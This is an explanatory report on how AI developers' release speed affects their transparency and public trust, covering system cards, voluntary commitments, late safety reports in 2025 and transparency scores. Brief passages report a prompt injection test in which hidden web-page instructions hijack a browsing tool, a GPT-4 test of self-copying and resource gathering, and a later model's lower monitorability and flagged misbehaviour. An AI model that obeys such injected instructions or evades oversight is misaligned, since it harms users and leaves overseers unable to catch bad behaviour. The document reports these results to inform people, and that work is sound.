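# Research speed, transparency and public trust in AI developers

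## What do speed, transparency and public trust mean for an AI developer?

An AI developer is a company or laboratory that trains artificial intelligence models, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains models that are among the most capable of their time. The boundary is loose, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

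Frontier developers compete to produce and release more capable systems. Governments, customers and researchers also expect them to tell the public how those systems work, what risks they carry and what has gone wrong. These demands can conflict, because a company may skip the explanations when it is in a hurry, or lose its lead if it explains everything. It is hard to judge how often this happens, and whether developers lose the public's trust as a result, when "speed", "transparency" and "trust" can each mean several things.

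### Three kinds of speed

Research speed is how fast a company's systems and know-how improve internally. Most of the argument concerns capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more, not research on making them safe. Release speed is how often customers get a new model. Announcement speed is how soon the company tells anyone about a result after getting it.

An AI developer can make an advance months before the public can use it. OpenAI finished training its model GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it in March 2023. During those seven months or so, the company tested and adjusted the model with help from more than 50 outside experts, while the public went on using weaker models.

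Release speed is the easiest kind of speed to observe. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares developers' documents about their models, shows eight OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to Astra, released in little more than a year. But counting releases is a poor way to measure research speed, because a developer may release several models that each improve only slightly on the last, or make a large advance during a period with few releases.

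People outside an AI company mostly can't see how fast its research is moving. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalls that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post, after the work was finished. Belfield suggests that companies state beforehand when a large training run will start and end, how much computing power it will use and how capable they expect the model to be.

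Announcements can also run ahead of releases. In a ranking of leading models, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate label for weights that a developer has promised but not shipped. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.)

### What a company can disclose, and to whom

Transparency means giving people outside the company significant information about its methods, risks, tests and incidents. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen companies out of 100 on it, and their questions give a fair idea of how much there is to tell:

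- methods, such as where the training data came from, how much computing the training took and what it cost;
- capabilities, meaning what the model can do, ideally with the code and prompts that let others repeat the tests;
- risks and test results, which take in the harms that the company considered, what its tests found before release and how well its safeguards work;
- incidents, where disclosure means telling the public or the authorities that an AI system has behaved harmfully or outside its instructions.

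Internal deployment also belongs on the list. This is a company's use of its own model, often before the public knows the model exists. Brundage and colleagues want outside inspectors to examine it, because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

A company can be open about some kinds of information but not others. Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to publish capability and risk tests but disclose the least about training data, computing and how people use the models.

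A developer can also share some facts with everyone and others only with a government. Belfield gives the example of a company that could tell the public that its protection against theft meets its promises, and tell its home government which level it has reached on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND, along with the details of its guards, staff checks and networks. Another option is a third-party audit, in which an outside body with access to non-public information examines a developer's systems or safety practices and publishes its conclusions without the secrets, much as an accountant does with a company's books.

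Rivals also see what a company discloses, and sometimes the company intends them to. Companies may warn each other about ways users have found to get round safeguards, and GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* treats such sharing separately from openness to the public. Belfield notes that competitors who privately exchange commercially sensitive information may run into competition law, whereas giving the same information to the public or a government should not raise that concern. A company that shares information only with officials and other firms can truthfully call itself open while ordinary people learn almost nothing.

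A developer can release a model's weights (its trained parameters) for download and still disclose little else about it, though people often take open weights as proof of transparency. Meta let outsiders download Llama 4 but published no technical report on it, and Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* puts the company's score at 31, down from 60 a year before. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the questions between the two editions. IBM, which also releases weights, scored 95. Researchers can use a model's weights to probe how it behaves, but not to find out which tests the developer ran before release or who uses the model for what.

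### System cards

Developers usually publish much of this information in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card, the older name. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for, what it is not for and how well it performs.

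Researchers had shown that commercial face-analysis software made disproportionate mistakes on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document where they could look up such errors. Mitchell and colleagues were worried about this unevenness, so they wanted test results broken down by group. They wrote two sample model cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. They did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

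The system card followed in February 2022. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed describing all the parts of a product and how they interact. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a first card, which covered how Instagram ranks posts. Meta reasoned that the same image classifier may do one job in a filter for harmful content and a different one in a recommender, so a card about the classifier alone leaves out most of what users experience.

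OpenAI drew on both ideas for its 2023 GPT-4 card, which is far longer than two pages. It still covers bias, but also weapons, cyberattacks and a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The testers concluded that it probably could not yet. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" and Google prefers model cards. The paper argues that the lack of a common structure makes products hard to compare. Whatever the format, the developer writes the document and decides what to include.

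### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more joined that September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight commitments, including attacking their own models, with outside help, to find flaws ("red-teaming"), guarding unreleased weights against theft, rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and marking AI-made images and sound.

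For transparency the important item is the sixth. The companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public release, covering its safety tests, its serious limitations, its effects on matters such as fairness, and the results of adversarial testing. The wording leaves a good deal of room:

- It applies only to models more powerful overall than anything already released.
- It concerns public releases, so a model in purely internal use falls outside it.
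- Companies need to report tests of dangerous capabilities only so far as publication is "responsible".
- It has no deadline.

The companies promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, but they did not promise to tell the public about incidents.

Six developers published safety policies for Britain's summit later that year. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, made the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, explaining what level of severe risk it considers intolerable, how it will check for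 that level, and what it will do on reaching it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in the extreme case.

In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies also promise to be publicly transparent about all this, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Governments should still get the more detailed information that the public cannot have. The principle is sensible, but no outside body decides what counts as disproportionate, so each company weighs its own secrets against the public's interest in them.

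METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Public trust is people's willingness to rely on a developer to act competently, honestly and with regard for their interests. A developer is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance, whatever people believe. Opinion polls can measure trust but not trustworthiness, and people may trust a developer that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does.

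In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described one way people can come to trust a model too much. The model sometimes stated falsehoods convincingly, and OpenAI warned that this could become more dangerous as the model grew more truthful, because people who find it right on subjects they know then rely on it where they could not catch a mistake. The same reasoning can mislead people about a company. Someone who has had good answers from a chatbot for a year has learned very little about whether its developer tests the model for help with weapons or would disclose a security breach.

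For trust that is too low, take a hypothetical case with a real setting. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. The reviewers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of them, though the companies could have run tests privately. Suppose that one of these companies did test its model with great care and kept the results to itself. A customer who assumed that it had tested nothing would be reasoning sensibly and would still be wrong about the company. (Whether any of the nine fits the description, outsiders cannot tell.)

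Public trust in an AI developer should match the facts, so more trust is better only if the developer has earned it. Brundage and colleagues call this "well-calibrated trust" and argue that transparency alone cannot produce it for frontier developers. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, others take an expert to interpret, and the public has reason to be wary of a company's assessment of itself.

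### Where speed and openness conflict, and where they don't

One conflict between speed and transparency is that disclosure takes time. Belfield thinks the burden is small, because a company planning a huge training run already has the dates, computing figures and risk forecasts on file, and writing them up costs a fraction of what the run does. That seems right for facts on file, but test results have to be produced first. OpenAI spent seven months testing GPT-4 and making the repairs that followed. The delay comes mostly from the testing, so a company that would have tested anyway loses little by publishing. Frequent updates add a difficulty. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it.

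Disclosure can also help rivals. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Both are real considerations, but OpenAI did not say which details would help a competitor and which would help someone dangerous, so readers cannot tell how much it withheld for safety. Belfield points out that a competitor who knows when a training run will end might reschedule its own release to come first, and that the same date would help schools, job centres and government testers prepare.

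Finally, bad news damages a developer's reputation, so companies have an incentive to announce successes immediately and delay reporting failures. Candour may even hurt a developer, because one that reports ten incidents looks worse than one that had ten and reported none. This makes incident counts hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing, which could mean more harm, more use or more willingness to report. Legal risk also discourages disclosure, since an honest description of training data might, as Belfield mentions, supply evidence for copyright lawsuits.

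Speed and openness can go together. A researcher who publishes a method the week it works lets others check it and build on it sooner. OpenAI released Evals, its software for testing models, as open source alongside its GPT-4 report, though it withheld much else in that report. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released the weights, the data and the training code. Telling government testers early when a model will be ready, as Belfield suggests, could shorten the wait for their evaluation.

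## Do faster releases leave the public less well informed?

Sometimes they do. In early 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a major new product weeks before publishing the safety report that should have come with it. But in 2026 Anthropic released one strong model after another with system cards of 200 or 300 pages, so a fast schedule doesn't have to mean late reports.

### How a fast schedule can cut disclosure

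Releasing models more often doesn't make their safety reports any quicker to write, so the reports can fall behind. Suppose a company releases a model every four weeks, and its only team of writers needs five weeks for each report and can't start before the model comes out. The first report is published five weeks after its model. The second model comes out in week 4, but the team is busy until week 5 and finishes the report in week 10, six weeks after the release. The delay grows by a week with each report. The thirteenth model comes out in week 48 and its report in week 65, by which time customers have four newer models to choose from.

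Starting earlier doesn't fix this. If the team begins five weeks before the first launch, the first report is on time, the second is a week late, the third two weeks late, and so on. A second team would fix it, because each team would then have eight weeks per report. The company in the example hired enough people to build a model every four weeks but not enough to report on one that often, so the delays result as much from its staffing decision as from its release speed.

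The company could also write fewer or shorter reports. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises a detailed technical report only once per model family. OpenAI sometimes covers a new version with an addendum to an older card, as its *Deployment safety* page shows for GPT-6.1 Terra. Both methods save work, but readers have to trust that the new version behaves much like the old one. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, doubted this in Google's case. In comments quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), Bankston pointed out that a version adapted for coding, say, can behave quite differently from the model it came from.

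Extra writers don't help when the testing period shrinks. If testers get one week for work that needs two months, the report may come out on time but contain little information. Testers may also have to start on an unfinished version of the model (a "checkpoint"), in which case the published results describe a slightly different model from the one people use. These problems are harder to notice than a late report, because only a specialist is likely to spot that a 40-page document leaves out an important test.

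The commitments that companies made in 2023 and 2024 cover only some releases, so a company in a hurry can also call its model a "preview", or deny that it is a frontier model, and argue that it does not have to publish a report yet. The label may be accurate, since some previews reach few people and change a lot before the final version. Gülen noted in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Google DeepMind lists no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

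The 2023 pledge doesn't require a company to report on a model that it keeps internal. Faster research makes this gap more serious even if the delay before release stays the same. If a company always uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, the public's information stays roughly right when progress is slow. But when progress is fast, staff may be using a model that can do things no published document describes.

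### The late and missing reports of 2025

OpenAI's Deep Research browses the web for up to half an hour and then writes a long report with references. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) announced it on 2 February for Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) followed 23 days later, on 25 February. That same day, the company began extending the tool to people who pay $20 a month (Willison, 2025).

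OpenAI says in the card that it tested the tool rigorously before the first launch and ran more human and automated tests before the wider one. That's a reasonable way to introduce a product, and the card may be better for the delay. But the Pro subscribers went more than three weeks without information relevant to their own use of the tool. For instance, web pages can contain hidden instructions that hijack a browsing model, an attack known as prompt injection. In OpenAI's hardest prompt injection test, 5 out of 27 attacks worked before the company added protections and 1 out of 38 worked afterwards. An outside tester had also used the tool to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

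Google's delay was longer and caused more controversy. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in late March 2025, advertising it as its most capable model. On 2 April a spokesperson said safety information was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published it a week later, as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. A longer report appeared in late June.

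Bankston called the April card "meager" and offered two explanations. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model left preview. The first would be more serious, because people would have been using a model that nobody had properly checked, rather than just waiting for results Google already had. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release, and called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". If that is right, the second explanation is more likely, but outsiders had no good way to tell from the six-page card.

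In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. The activist group PauseAI published the letter, and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, described its demands. The signatories wanted Google to:

- count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a set timetable;
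- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of the tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. When asked in April, it had not said whether they had. The reply didn't make clear when the institute had tested the model, which is presumably why the lawmakers wanted dates.

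The 2023 pledge almost certainly covered Google's model, as Nolan and Kahn argue, but it set no deadline, so a company can publish a report months late without violating its wording. The lawmakers' first demand was aimed at this weakness. A "preview" that anyone can open in a browser exposes people to the same risks as a finished product, and the report is most useful to them when they start using the model.

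OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1. The company launched this family of models on 14 April 2025 and said they outperformed some of its existing models, especially at programming. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to an extract on AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, did better than GPT-4.1 on many tests.

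OpenAI had a fair case on the wording of the 2023 pledge, which covers only models more powerful overall than any already released. Still, the company was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, and its tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, though below the level at which it would have refused to release the model. As Kahn and Nolan point out, nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a safety report, so it was able to produce a report that week but decided against one for GPT-4.1, which it didn't consider as important.

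Meta released Llama 4 that spring with a card about as brief as Google's, and AI safety researchers criticised it for the same reasons. Google eventually published a longer report, but Meta did not. Nolan quotes no reply from Meta.

Critics blamed competition for this. Bankston spoke of "a race to the bottom", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. That's plausible, but neither had evidence from inside the companies that faster releases caused the gaps. In the same months, the new Trump administration had also revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and was telling companies that growth mattered more than safety rules. Companies may have disclosed less because they were in a hurry, or because the government that had asked for the promises in 2023 no longer seemed to care about them.

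### Testing time cut from months to days

The most direct evidence that hurry reduced what OpenAI could report came from the Financial Times on 11 April 2025. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had once allowed months for safety testing but now gave testers only days (summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). It cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while o3's testers had days, and the sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*).

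OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. It said that automated tests had made the work quicker, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This argument has some merit, because a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a company testing its tenth model already has the questions. The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how good the testing was. The eight people were also anonymous, so readers couldn't judge how much of the process each had seen.

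Testers can find out what a determined criminal could do with a model by training it further, for example on specialised biology data, and then testing it again. This is slow and expensive, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for its newer models. The company answered that no standard requires the procedure and that it documents its methods openly. Both points may be true, but a reader of the report couldn't learn how dangerous o3-mini might become after such training.

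The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, or unfinished versions of its models, and then released later versions. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. OpenAI does warn in its Deep Research card that the exact figures for the version in use may differ from the published ones.

In May 2025 OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it can update some test results between system cards. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presents the page as a response to claims that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously. Such a page can keep published results current, but it doesn't make up for tests that nobody ran.

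### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

These cases involve three companies over a few months. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the best-known measurement for the whole industry, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large model that can serve many purposes.) For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked each company 100 questions about its flagship model and gave one point for each satisfactory disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern what goes into a model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 what happens after release.

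Companies earn points only for disclosure, so one that publishes poor test results scores as well as one that publishes good ones. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the questionnaire.

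The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 67–75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
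| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

Most of the 17-point drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49, so they account for about half the drop. The absence of five developers that scored fairly high in 2024 explains about three more points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by five or six points. Seven of the nine scored lower and two scored higher, IBM by 31 points.

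The researchers had also changed most of the questions, keeping only 9 of the 100, altering 36 and adding 55 new ones. Several became stricter. A company could once earn a point by stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. Some questions became easier, since a company could earn a point by explaining that only its cloud supplier knew the answer. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024 but left the job to the researchers in 2025. Companies that write their own tend to score about twice as high. With so many changes, a fall of five or six points is weak evidence that the nine companies became more secretive.

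The 2024 average was also unusually high because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports that year, and the companies disclosed new information on about 17 questions each. Even after the fall, the average was four points above its 2023 level of 37, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Some companies did disclose less than before, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still disclosed what kind of chips it used but no longer how many. The GPT-4 system card explained in some detail how OpenAI caught and punished misuse, but the o3 card contains much less on the subject. These examples are better evidence of decline than the average because each compares what one company disclosed about the same subject at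 different times, but there are too few to show how common such declines are.

Companies also became less willing to take part. The share of those contacted that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, which is almost the only time anyone in the study gives lack of time as a reason. Another said it wasn't really an AI developer. When participating companies explained why they had withheld an answer, they generally mentioned trade secrets or security.

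Two of the hundred questions matter more than the total score for judging the effect of speed. The first is whether the company tested the model's capabilities before release and published the results at release, and twelve of the thirteen companies did. The second is whether it did the same for risks, and only four did: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. If companies were just too rushed to write up their results, the capability results ought to be late too. Risk tests can take longer, which may explain part of the difference. But Wan and colleagues point to incentives, because good capability results help to sell the model, while published risks could help someone sue the company.

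No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared yet, so the scores describe models that were new in the first half of 2025.

### What companies publish after a release

The closest thing to an update is the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with researchers and campaigners. The group reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how openly 13 organisations document the effects of their models once people are using them. It rated the progress of the "practice leaders" and of the rest of the field as significant, moderate or limited, rather than scoring the organisations out of 100.

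The leaders made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models. They made moderate progress in researching social effects, reporting incidents and rule-breaking, and sharing user feedback. The rest of the field made limited progress in reporting incidents. Its progress in sharing usage information is rated "limited" in one table of the report's summary and "moderate" in another. According to Partnership on AI, the public now has more information than ever about AI use and possible effects on jobs, but doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report the child sexual abuse material that people make with AI or upload to it, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown.

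The speed of releases does not explain this pattern well. By 2025 Anthropic had analyzed a million conversations and published what people use its model for, so it could presumably count at least some kinds of misuse in the same conversations. Partnership on AI also observes that new laws and voluntary promises increasingly direct information privately to governments and other companies. If that continues, officials could become better informed about AI while the public learns less, regardless of how fast companies release models.

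### Companies that kept up

Companies in the same race disclose very different amounts, which suggests that speed doesn't decide how much a company discloses. In early 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were all competing to build the best model, and their disclosure scores were 46, 41, 35 and 14. The gap was wider on the questions about risk, of which Anthropic and OpenAI each satisfied 60%, Google 20% and xAI none. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices are a core factor, and Stanford's summary of the study gives the same explanation.

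IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question, including those about data and cost that the biggest developers refuse to answer, but not that it can do so while competing for the lead. IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, a small sum in this industry, and it sells to businesses, which want to know about training data and legal risks before they buy. Nobody has measured the speed of all these companies and compared it with their openness, so even the comparison among the four leaders relies on a rough judgement that they were moving about equally fast.

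The system cards of 2026 are a harder test, because releases came quickly that year and the models were far more powerful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, although the 2023 pledge didn't require a report on that model because Anthropic held it back from general release. The *System Card* (2026) for the next in the series, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, appeared on launch day, 9 June. The *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed twelve weeks later, on 1 September. The June card runs to 319 pages, and by September Anthropic had also produced cards for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

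The cards show signs of hurry. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it had wrongly attributed to the new one. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. Two days after the June launch, it fixed several charts labeled with the wrong model's name. But Anthropic listed the corrections at the front of each card, and readers were surely better off getting a long report with a few mistakes than waiting three weeks for a flawless one.

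These documents are more than advertising, because they can include unfavourable results about a company's new flagship model. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model's "monitorability" is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes bad behaviour harder for overseers to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports a better result from a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

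Google also published often. Its list has sixteen Gemini cards dated between 19 February and 5 November 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. Each date may refer to the first publication or to a later update, so the list doesn't show whether all sixteen were on time.

Even long cards leave out a lot. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose Fable 5's size, architecture, training data or training methods. More time would do little to change that, because the company already knows these details and prefers to keep them secret.

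Faster releases also give readers less time to study each system card. In a review of the June card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentator who reviews each card used the heading "Another Week Another Giant System Card" and skipped much of what hadn't changed since the last one. The September review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, concentrated on the changes from the start. That's a sensible way to keep up, but few members of the public will read even the review. A researcher who needs two or three months to check a company's tests independently may finish after the next model is on sale.

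## Should developers publish their methods and capabilities promptly?

The case for prompt publication is strong for safety findings and for facts about a company's tests, and much weaker for the training methods behind the most capable models. Whether to publish what a model can do is harder to judge, because doing so helps governments and the public prepare but also lets rivals see how fast they need to move.

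### The case for publishing

Outsiders can find mistakes that a developer has missed, but only in work they can see. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that outside scrutiny may help safety more than performance. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on how capable their model is, so they can't fool themselves about that for long, but they can go on wrongly believing that it is safe. Outsiders may also put more of their effort into safety, because they don't profit when the model performs better.

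Developers can get some of this help without publishing. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an essay by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, describes "structured access", in which approved outsiders study a model in a secure setting, independently of the company. This keeps dangerous details away from criminals. But because outsiders need approval, an academic who might have spotted a problem may never see the model.

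Publication also spreads the benefits of research. Code and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, so a method that one company publishes can soon be in use everywhere. The usual objection is that companies fund research for profit and would do less of it if they had to give the results away. Bostrom takes this seriously but lists several reasons why they would still do some research. The inventor has a head start while others work out how to copy the idea. A company that does its own research understands other people's better. It can also give away software and sell support for it. Bostrom thinks one company's decision to publish would probably speed up progress, while a rule that made every company publish could speed it up or slow it down.

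Publishing also takes staff time. The Allen Institute releases its models along with the data and training code, and the researcher who wrote the Interconnects essay no longer rushes out every result, because each release brings users who need support.

Finally, publication could stop a few companies from becoming too powerful. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". But people also need computers to run it on. Bostrom expects that if everyone had the same algorithms, access to computing power would matter more, and influence over AI would follow existing wealth and political power more closely. That may be better than leaving it with one secretive laboratory, but many people would still have little influence.

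### GPT-2 and the danger of misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, and held back the weights of its larger versions. It feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Over the following months it released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) recounts that the term came from computer security, as did much of the criticism. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them complained that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was taking several months. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by saying that such models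 weren't dangerous. Later, when his own team published a similar model, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness, because researchers needed the tools to prepare defences.

This reasoning works well for software flaws. Programmers can often fix a flaw completely within a few weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users. Criminals might well have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI misuse is usually like this. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising each other by voice, which no update can change and few people would want to give up.

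To judge a particular publication, they compare what attackers would gain from it with what defenders would gain. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use the research but couldn't have done it themselves. A large state might have been able to build GPT-2 without OpenAI's help, and a petty fraudster might have had no idea what to do with the paper, so the people to worry about were somewhere in between. It also matters what the developer releases:

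- the idea in a paper helps skilled groups that had not thought of it;
- code helps people who could not have written it from the paper;
- weights help people who cannot afford to train the model.

Defenders gain if a publication alerts them to a problem they hadn't noticed and they have the resources to fix it. But some of them, such as Facebook, employ many AI researchers and may not need the help. Publishing a tool that detects AI-written text can even help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to help people detect such articles. When the team discarded the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, and an attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same.

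Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That seems right when many groups have made similar progress. The excuse is even weaker for a company months ahead of everyone else, because waiting can give defenders those months to prepare.

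They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth, so this doesn't settle whether publishing is worthwhile overall. Their framework also leads to different conclusions for different capabilities. When a model finds flaws in software, the flaws can be repaired, so there is a good case for telling the software's makers first and the public later. That case doesn't extend to publishing the method for building such a model, because anyone who used it could look for flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

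### Why Bostrom expects openness to tighten the race

Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing all relevant code and publishing ideas as promptly as practical. Nearly any increase in openness seems good to him in the near term, but he worries about the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people.

He expects openness to speed up that race a little, because developers can build on each other's work rather than repeat it. He is more concerned that openness would bring the competitors closer together. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

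Bostrom considers a safety mechanism that would take six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system was finished. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still be first. One with a two-month lead could do it only by letting a competitor go ahead, perhaps one that didn't intend to do the work. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

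This argument applies less to research published many years before the critical stage, because the ideas would have spread by then anyway. So a developer could publish freely at first and become secretive later. But if people know a developer may stop publishing when its work becomes really valuable, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits. OpenAI has roughly followed this path, whether or not for this reason.

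Bostrom treats openness about safety differently, calling it "unambiguously good" so long as it doesn't give away too much else. Sharing training methods strengthens competitors, but a competitor that copies a safety technique becomes less likely to cause an accident. He also favours openness about a developer's goals and who controls it, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to cut corners. He is undecided about openness on capabilities, which helps society plan but may make the race worse.

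Safety techniques can be hard to separate from other techniques. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also a better product.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the worry about racing into mathematical form. Their model works like this:

1. There are n teams. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
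2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
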